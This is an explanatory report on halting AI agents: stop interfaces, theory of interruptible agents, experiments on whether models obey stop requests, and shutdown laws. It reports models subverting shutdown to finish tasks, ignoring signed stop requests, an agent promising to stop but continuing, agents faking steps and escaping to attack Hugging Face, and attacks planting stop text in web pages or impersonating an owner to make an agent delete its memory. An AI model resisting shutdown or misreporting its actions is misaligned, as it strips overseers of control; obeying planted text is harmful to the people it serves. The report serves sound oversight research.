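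The file has many of the headings a stop needs, but it can't stop anything by itself. The agent reads it at startup, and unless a conventional program also enforces the limits, they are only instructions that the model might not follow. Like robots.txt, the file depends on the other side's software to comply. E also can't write the file, because it belongs to B's project.

The template's limits would also have missed E's problem, since the false bookings cost nothing and none of them failed. The website calls the file an open standard but also offers the site's address for sale, so B shouldn't assume agents will recognise it.

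OpenAI's new rule for pausing suspicious test runs also leaves the decision inside the company.

### What thirty agents offered

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way for users to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four agents that can work without supervision: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

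The researchers didn't test the agents, so some of the documented stop buttons might not work, and some agents might have stop buttons that aren't documented. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Some of the products have probably changed since then.

A stop button may not stop the right thing. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If B used one of these, halting the false bookings would also halt the agent that was finding beds for the stranded tour group. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, had little chance to step in before the agent finished.

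An outsider first has to recognise the agent, and the index found less support for this. For 21 of the 30 agents, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with AI. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that websites can check. Six looked much like an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

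Only one of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. The signature identifies the product but not the customer using it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system have its own identifier, linked to information about that instance. One reason they gave was that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

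### What E can do on Saturday night

E can't directly trigger any of these stops. B's program can cancel its own MCP requests and, if it has delegated work, its A2A tasks. B could use CrowdStrike's switch if it had bought one, which seems unlikely for a small travel agency. D can revoke the agent's tokens, and an identity provider can end its session. If B's agent fills in D's web form like a human visitor, the protocols' cancel messages don't apply to the bookings.

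So E has to complain to D, the only company in the chain that both knows E and can shut the agent out without B's help. If E writes to D on Saturday evening and D's staff read the message on Monday morning, the agent can keep booking for about 36 hours. An access token that lasts an hour too long is a much smaller problem. D could avoid most of that delay by giving E a button that suspends bookings by agents, and it could build one without waiting for a standard. But the button would work only on agents that D can recognise, and every booking site might design its own version.

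### A minimal common interface

A common interface for outsiders would need to cover at least seven things. B would publish some in advance, and others would be part of the stop request or the reply.

| Field | What it would contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signed number for this agent and its deployer | Agent 12, run by B |
| Contact | A staffed telephone number and an address for stop requests | B's weekend line, with A's as a backup |
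| Level of stop | What to stop, and for how long | Suspend bookings at E's restaurant for 24 hours |
| Proof of authority | Who is asking, and what gives them the right | D's signed confirmation that E runs the restaurant |
| Acknowledgement | One reply when the request arrives and another when the agent has stopped | Received at 21.04, suspended at 21.05 |
| Safe state | What the agent must finish or undo first, and what must keep running | Complete any half-made change; keep finding hotel rooms |
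| Restart | Who may restart the agent, and on what conditions | A person at B, after telling D what went wrong |

On Saturday night, E would press a button next to one of the suspicious bookings. D would read the agent's number from the booking, check that E runs the restaurant, and send B's program a signed request to suspend bookings there for a day. B's program would let the agent finish any change already in progress, then refuse further requests from the model to book at E's restaurant. The agent could carry on with its other work.

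The replies should come from B's program, not from the model, because agents in the Hugging Face attack faked steps. D can also check its own records to see whether the bookings have stopped. If no reply arrived within two minutes, California's limit for robotaxi companies, D would block the agent's login. Blocking the login would matter most with a careless or dishonest deployer, because it doesn't rely on anything B has built.

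The interface could also carry a request to cancel the false bookings, though an override like that should need stronger proof than a halt.

Much of the interface already exists. The agent card could hold the contact, the A2A task has a status, and the "session revoked" message has room for a reason that a restaurant owner could understand. Proof of authority would need more work. D can confirm that E runs a restaurant, but someone attacked in an agent's blog post, as Shambaugh was, may have no account with the site that hosts the post. The site would need another way to check that person's claim, or would have to accept some false claims.

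### Agreeing now or waiting

The protocols are still changing quickly, so there is good reason not to standardize every detail. Ghumare writes that almost all the field-level details in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, are now wrong. MCP introduced tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), the feature moved out of the core specification because developers who used it in real products found so much to redesign.

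The redesign also removed the November version's function for listing tasks, the Agentic AI Foundation reports. On a badly configured server, the list could have shown one customer the IDs of another customer's tasks. Because a server may accept an ID as proof of a right to the task, the first customer might then have been able to cancel the other's work. If a law had copied the November version, vendors might have had to keep the function after its designers dropped it.

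Waiting also causes problems, as it did with lift keys, and agents are spreading much faster than lifts did. With every month that passes without a standard, more software will need converting later, and vendors have more time to build incompatible stop functions that their customers come to depend on.

Software is easier to change than a lock, though, and a standard can allow for changes. An A2A agent can support both the old and new versions of the protocol, so callers that haven't updated can still reach it. A stop standard could also define what each field means and let each protocol decide how to encode it, much as ISO 13850 leaves the braking to the machine's designer.

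A flaw shared by all vendors is harder to guard against. If every agent accepted the same stop message, one mistake in how they checked it could let an attacker halt agents from every vendor, as a forged signal halted trains across Poland. A shared flaw might also make every vendor's stop fail under the same conditions, and nobody would find out until an emergency.

Some of this risk exists already. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and they warned that an outage or a safety problem in one of them could affect many products at once. A common stop would add another weak point. But if every vendor kept its own stop, more flaws would probably remain, because fewer people would test each design.

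Limiting E's request to bookings at E's restaurant would help contain a shared flaw, since an attacker who fooled D couldn't halt agents everywhere. Each vendor could also write its own code for checking the message, so that one programming error wouldn't affect them all, though a mistake in the standard still would. D's power to block a login should stay separate from the stop message so that D can still use it when the message fails.

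Identity and contact details look like the safest fields to agree on first. If they are wrong or badly designed, E makes a useless phone call, and the vendors can correct the format later. A badly designed halt could leave a tour group without hotel rooms or let a restaurant harm a rival's business. The fields for the level of stop, the safe state and restarting would benefit from a trial on a few booking sites before becoming compulsory.

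## Experiments on whether agents halt when told to

A stop request may reach an AI agent as text for the model to read, and the model may then produce another step of the task instead of stopping. Engineers call a system interruptible if people can stop it while it is running without the system resisting or evading the stop. Corrigibility is a broader term for an AI system's disposition to accept correction from people. Years before anyone could test language models for these properties, theorists gave reasons to doubt that capable agents would have either one.

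### What a robot gains by avoiding the switch

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it receives nothing. A trip outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody switches it off. If it also found a way to disable the switch, every trip would yield the full 1. Training would favour both behaviours, even in a robot with no instinct for survival, because interruptions reduce its reward.

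Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, avoid the problem. Q-learning bases the value of each step on the best action the robot could take next, even if a person then forces it to do something else. The trip's value therefore stays at 1, so the robot keeps going out and has no reason to tamper with the switch. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, including a forced shutdown, and so gives the trip a value of 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa removes this bias. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

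While an agent is still learning, the guarantee holds only if the button sometimes fails to work, because otherwise the agent may never find out what happens when it carries on. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to work at all times, so only an agent that has finished learning could meet both the standard and the condition for the guarantee. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether their result extends to policy search, the family of methods that includes most of the reward-based training now used on language models. They did not intend to let just anyone interrupt the agent. Their button can be a digitally signed message, and only the designers decide what counts as one.

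The warehouse robot treats its rewards as a complete and correct measure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that is unsure what people want. Suppose there are no boxes left to sort, and a trip outside is worth 1 to the owner on a dry day and -0.5 on a wet day, when rain damages the robot. Dry and wet days are equally likely, and only the owner can see the weather. If the robot disables its off switch and goes out, the expected value is half of 1 minus half of 0.5, or 0.25. If it leaves the switch alone, the owner stops it on wet days, so the expected value is half of 1, or 0.5. The robot does better by keeping the switch because the owner knows something it doesn't.

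This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the owner wants. If it also thinks the owner may press the switch by mistake, it does better to disable the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is too unsure of people's wishes can't choose anything useful to do. By this reasoning, B's agent should defer to E about the tables at E's restaurant, but hardly at all about whether a tour group needs hotel rooms.

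*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with their own shutdown button. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press, whichever it prefers. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

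Suppose the warehouse robot can disable its switch in the time it takes to sort one box. Compared with staying indoors, it loses 0.6 now and gains 0.4 on every later trip. A robot that looks one trip ahead will leave the switch alone, but one that looks ten trips ahead will disable it, for a net gain of 3.4. An agent also needs to look ahead to do any long job, so a vendor can't remove that ability without making the agent less useful.

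In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat what it finds on a walk and still drop it when told to. An agent that cares about people's preferences could likewise take a stop request as evidence that continuing would do harm. The objection to the theorem is fair, but it does not show whether real agents respond to requests this way.

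Thorstad also criticises a remedy based on Thornley's work. Cullen and colleagues trained simple simulated agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so the agents gained nothing by prolonging a run. But such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a longer one in which it could collect more coins. Thorstad points out that the resulting loss can be as large as the value of the longer run.

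### Agents that carried on

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials and found that several leading models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown.

Thorstad objects to reading much into this. The experiment used one kind of task, with no serious harm at stake, and most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models. The shutdown also conflicted with the models' orders to complete a task, and nothing indicated that it would do anything except interrupt that task. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Giving the reason for the shutdown also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace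 the model.

The models in those experiments are now old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for seven newer ones. The researchers cut off recordings of agents doing programming work partway through, inserted a stop request into each and recorded the model's response. Some requests were as plain as "Stop now, please", while others cited a system failure or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone or refuse, and it could first ask a separate program to check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature.

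Across 63,000 trials with this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2. In recordings of real developers' sessions, they failed to stop in 1.4% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of cases in all three settings.

On the programming tests, most of the models that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing, so "resistance" is too strong a word for many of the failures. One model, Kimi K3, treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Other responses questioned whether the request was genuine, although few of these models had used the signature check. But in the real sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request.

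Biyani and colleagues also ran the two programming tests without a signature check. In another experiment without the check, they planted a stop request in files and database results that the agent read while working. The agent should have ignored this request, since anyone could have put it there. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
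|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini looks very obedient in the first two columns, but it obeyed nearly any stop request, even one with no identified sender. Fable 5 and Qwen almost never obeyed a planted request, but without a check they also ignored many genuine ones. A model that can't tell where a request comes from has to either obey some planted requests or ignore some genuine ones. The check made a large difference to some models. With it, Fable 5 ignored no genuine requests, and Qwen ignored about a quarter as many as before. With only 32 planted requests per model, small differences in the last column mean little.

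These trials were replays, and the researchers blocked the models' commands, so a reply that agreed to stop doesn't prove that a live agent would have shut down. An agent that talked its operator out of sending a stop request would count as fully compliant. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers asked two other models how much each transcript looked like an evaluation. The replays of real sessions scored about the same as transcripts of ordinary use, while the two programming tests were easy to recognise.

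### Stop signals in what an agent reads

D could try to stop agents without their vendors' help by putting a stop signal in its web pages. Munirathinam proposes a standard line of text for this, the Recuse Signal, which any server could send to ask an agent to stay out or halt.

The position of the halt signal largely determined whether some agents noticed it. Two old OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never mentioned a signal at the end of a command's output but always acknowledged one that arrived as a message in the conversation. They still didn't stop in any of the 40 trials, and on average they ran two or three more commands, which was most of the remaining job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the signal in the output. A milder signal to slow down had no measurable effect on any model, so a standard with a "slow down" level would have to enforce it some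 other way.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, study a harder case: an agent already doing harm on its user's instructions. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, tests external kill switches, which work through what the agent reads or connects to, without access to the model. It covers only text signals. Web-browsing agents receive 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, collecting personal data and probing websites for weaknesses. The second page the agent opens contains the stop signal.

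Lee and colleagues count a run as a success if the agent halts as soon as it encounters the signal. They exclude runs in which the model had already refused on its own, because models differ greatly in how often they do so. Without a signal, Google's Gemma 4 continued to the end in 99.5% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 37.8%.

The researchers compared four signals. The first was a handwritten command to stop, and the second was a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws. The third, AutoGuard, was a text that a program refined by trial and error until models that read it concluded their task was illegitimate. The fourth was a string of characters that a program optimised against one small model. The researchers also tested each signal on a GPT-5.2 agent doing 250 harmless tasks.

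| Signal | Harmful agents stopped, average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

A single signal can work on several vendors' models, but its effect varies widely between them. AutoGuard's program developed its text using different models from those in the benchmark, and the text still stopped 98% of runs with one version of a Grok-4.3 agent. Averaged over all four signals, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of runs and Gemma 4 in only 9%. The legal notice stopped a GPT-5.2 agent in 73% of runs and Gemma 4 in about 3%. It had almost no effect on a Qwen model whose safety training had been removed.

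A hostile deployer can also tell the agent in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages. When the agent's standing instructions did this, AutoGuard's average success fell to 16%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent still running saw the signal. A real agent might never open the right page, or might drop the text before it reached the model. Each result also comes from a single run.

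The last column of the table shows that an attacker could use the same channel to stop useful agents. The command and the legal notice stopped almost all harmless work. AutoGuard was more selective but still stopped most of it. The optimised string spared more harmless tasks, mainly because it rarely stopped agents at all. A rival who could get a hidden line of text onto E's page at D, perhaps in a customer review, might turn away every assistant trying to book a table for a real guest.

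Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only on pages where agents can do serious damage, such as payment or account settings pages. On D's site, that would be the booking page, which genuine guests' agents also visit. In the longer term, they favour an authenticated channel through which a site's operator can tell agents what the site allows.

### Stopping for a stranger

Attackers can sometimes succeed without hidden text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of a computer. One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate.

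The researcher opened a private channel under the same false name, and this time the agent accepted the name. The agent deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues report in their summary that the agent also complied with a request to shut down, but their screenshot shows only preparations for a shutdown.

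A Discord account number stays the same when the user changes names, so a conventional program could have compared the numbers in both channels. The agent's defence failed because it relied on the model to compare them, and in the new channel the model had no record of the earlier attempt.

The same agent also promised to stop but didn't. After it disclosed private details, a user pressured it until it agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new wrote to it because it couldn't mute itself. When its real owner told it to stay, it agreed at once. An outsider who received only the agent's promise could not have known that the promise was unreliable.

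### What to require of the model

Vendors can't promise that a model will always stop, but they can measure how often it does. A standard could set a common test with a maximum failure rate. The test would need several kinds of task, since Qwen failed in 0.9% of trials on one programming test and 11.7% on another. It would also need both planted and genuine stop requests, because otherwise a vendor could pass by training a model to stop for anybody.

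The standard could also require the model to leave its work in a safe state when it stops and report what it hasn't finished. Orseau and Armstrong named a version of this as an open problem: an agent that knows an interruption is coming should prepare for it without trying to avoid it. The model's cooperation would be valuable because B's program can block an action but may not be able to tell that a tour group is between hotels.

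At the average failure rate on SWE-bench, about eight of every 1,000 agents would keep working after a genuine, signed stop request. The halt therefore has to come from outside the model. Munirathinam tested a small program that reads every result on its way to the model and ends the agent's run as soon as the halt signal appears. It worked in all 120 trials, across six models, as expected, because it doesn't give the model a chance to continue. The same models stopped by themselves in only 23% of trials.

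As tested, though, this program would stop for anyone who copied the signal, as the Polish trains did. To prevent that, it would have to check a signature first. It also controls only what passes through it, so an agent that had started a second program on another server could continue there until someone revoked its credentials or cut its connection.

The order of the steps also matters. B's program should block new bookings at E's restaurant before it sends the model the stop message, so that a model that ignores the message still can't book another table there.

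## Laws and bills on shutting down AI systems

No American statute gives an official the power to halt a running AI system, according to Perez. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose things, and Congress has passed nothing on the subject. In June 2026, however, the US government stopped two AI models by ordering their vendor to cut off users.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

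On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. But Fable 5 had classifiers, programs that sort requests, which passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users, including Americans.

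The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

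The government had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, it made Fable 5 available worldwide again. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI have almost no provisions for a company to repair a specific fault and then get permission to restart.

The order worked quickly because the government knew whose models it wanted to stop, and because they ran on computers the vendor controlled. One company could do everything necessary, so differences between vendors' controls did not matter. The case is weaker evidence about how much disruption a shutdown causes, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and few businesses can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that had been on sale for a year would probably do far more damage.

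That summer, the government also got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 without ordering it to. OpenAI agreed to the request under protest, based on voluntary agreements. An executive order on AI from early June, a week before the directive, recognised the risks from agents but did not establish who may order a halt.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions OpenAI's escaped agents and the export controls on Anthropic as background.

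Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the department would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue rules for the largest AI companies. A company would need to be able to do four things with its system:

- stop it producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk
- shut it down altogether

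The third ability is the one that would matter to E, because A could use it to suspend only B's account. B's agent would lose its model, and every other customer could carry on. Under the bill, even a breach of A's terms of service can count as the risk. But A or the department has to identify the account, and the bill gives someone like E no procedure for asking them to.

The rules would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a new model would be exempt in its first year because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. If the phrase means large AI systems in general, revenue from the company's older models would count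 too. DHS would have to update the definitions every year and could settle the question then.

The bill does not create a common interface. DHS would publish standards for shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary. They would also be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the compulsory rules, so companies might already have built their own versions. The lack of a common interface would matter less for DHS than for a firefighter or a restaurant owner, because DHS would be dealing with a handful of companies and could learn how each one's controls work.

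### When the department could give an order

DHS could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first. Four kinds of event count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
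- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its developer or operator loses control of it.

The second kind sets a very high bar, while the fourth sets a very low one. Under the bill, a system is out of control if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or obtaining its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it doesn't limit the definition to them or require any harm. B presumably didn't intend its agent to fill a restaurant with guests who didn't exist, so the bill, read literally, could cover E's empty tables as a loss of control that allows the federal government to act against A.

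The order has to be proportionate to the incident. When drafting its rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system down, switching off one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

A company that received an order would have to keep the model weights and the system's activity data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would not have to notify people the system had harmed. DHS would then check compliance by inspecting the site or the data. In July, OpenAI staff reported that all work with a family of research models had stopped, but six days later they found another version still running, which is a good argument for this check.

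Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. At the higher maximum, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a full year's revenue from the technology after 25 days. However, the bill excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed during an emergency might pay nothing if it repaired the switch in that time. The bill doesn't require regular tests that could reveal the defect earlier.

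### A bill written before the breach

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, and they presented it as a response. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out and a week before OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

This may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the rules cover systems offered to other companies or people. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and nearly all of them ran on a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment.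 But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could rely on that phrase.

Even without the exemption, the bill would have helped little in the crucial week of 13 to 20 July, because DHS has to address its order to a company and nobody knew which one. The bill's reporting rule wouldn't have identified the company in time either, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

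At the end of November, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January.

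### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes how he revived the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents with rogue agents.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. One option was a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, with an outside organisation continually checking that it works. The order itself does not require a kill switch. The four advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jason Goldman, a former White House official, according to the Governor of California's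 *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Goldman said that whether anyone can reliably shut a model down is one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says companies would have to develop procedures for shutting down their models and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports. Lieu's bill, by contrast, would let DHS order a stop without first giving the company a chance to act.

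Waiting for a refusal protects companies from hasty officials, but it takes time, and the agents at Hugging Face spread through its servers in less than a day. OpenAI also didn't know about the attack, so it never refused to stop the agents, and a power that depends on a refusal has no obvious use in that situation.

The proposals on testing and reporting may be more useful than the shutdown power. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which Lieu's bill doesn't require. They would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. The shorter limit would help a shared contact point for victims, but only with incidents the company has noticed.

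Someone has to judge the demonstrations, and a law that Newsom signed in September creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI models for safety. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish how these organisations can apply. Their independence is also in doubt. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which can choose whether to keep working with them. The advisers suggested that state officials consider assigning the auditors instead.

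None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom is about to leave office. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". For now, the state is relying on the courts. In the week of the recommendations, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks.

Congress could still block part of the plan. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would threaten California's verification and reporting proposals more clearly than the state's shutdown power. According to a summary that one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, but Broadband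 Breakfast reports that the bill's text does not yet include this change. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace some state rules, but opposes a federal standard that would bar states from setting stricter ones.

If California ordered a shutdown, the company might face the same difficulty Anthropic faced in June. Location is easier to establish than nationality, but a customer in California can connect through another state. A company facing heavy fines might find it safer to switch the model off everywhere, in which case California's decision would affect users worldwide.

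### Stop buttons in the EU and Korea

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to include a way to stop them. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, for instance to people's health or rights, must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

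These rules give the power to stop a system to the deployer's staff, who are closest to it and can often act fastest, but not to outsiders. B's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case, because the Act does not list restaurant reservations among high-risk uses.

The Act could lead to a common stop button, though it doesn't prescribe one. A maker that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, as with emergency stops on machinery, and such a standard could specify how to interrupt a system and what the safe state is. Perez argues that without those details, the article leaves open who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, what to do if the system evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

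Article 93 gives the European Commission a power closer to the American proposals. The Commission can ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a company that doesn't comply.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization also provides for an "emergency shutdown" of "intelligent information services". The term covers services as well as the technology behind them, so the Korean provision, like the European one, applies to more than the few companies that train the largest models.

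### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, bills, guidelines and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

The count depends on which forty instruments Perez chose, so "seven of forty" is not a measure of the world's laws. It also predates California's November recommendations. But the gap about restarting is easy to confirm in the American and European texts:

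| Instrument | Who must be able to stop the system | Who may order a stop | On what grounds | When it may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Anthropic, which had no advance duty | Commerce Department | A demonstrated way past the safeguards | After Anthropic had blocked it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The largest AI companies | DHS, after consulting | A covered incident has occurred | No rule |
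| California's recommendations | Developers of large AI systems | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency | No bill yet |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers of high-risk systems | The deployer, which must also suspend use itself | Reason to think there is a risk | No rule |

The June restart is the only one with known conditions, which the two sides worked out as they went along. Under Lieu's bill, a company that had fixed the fault could petition DHS to reconsider, but only within 48 hours of the order, and fixing Fable 5 took more than two weeks. The company could still go to court within 60 days, but the court would review whether the order was lawful and might say little about whether the repair was good enough.

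Perez proposes two layers of reform. The first would make sure that a dangerous system can be stopped. It would impose a duty to maintain a working stop at every site where somebody can halt an agent, so B, C and D would each need one, not just A. Officials would have emergency authority to order infrastructure companies, such as cloud and network operators, to carry out a stop. Regulators and independent evaluators would also have an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends.

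The second layer, for when the stop fails, calls for redundancy and fallbacks that work without AI. For the stranded tour group, the fallback could be as simple as a person at B with a telephone and a list of hotels.

The duty at every site improves on bills that name only the developer, because an agent that loses its model may still have a running program and a working login. But it would be expensive for small firms. A travel agency with four employees may have nobody to maintain and test a stop. As with factory machines, it may be better to put B's share of the duty on its supplier. Perez's plan also lets more people stop an agent by mistake, which makes rules for coordination and restarting more urgent.

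### Objections to a government switch

The title of an article by Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, expresses a common fear that Lieu's bill would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". A news report on Lieu's website, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives this reading some support by describing a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous".

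The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred. DHS must report to Congress on each order, and the company can challenge it in a federal appeals court. Lieu argues that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

The June directive is a strong argument for Lieu's side. The government stopped two models without a kill-switch law and never stated its legal basis. DHS could not have given that order under the bill, because a way to bypass a model's safeguards would not by itself be a covered incident if no harm had been shown. But the bill would leave export-control law unchanged, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could keep using those controls.

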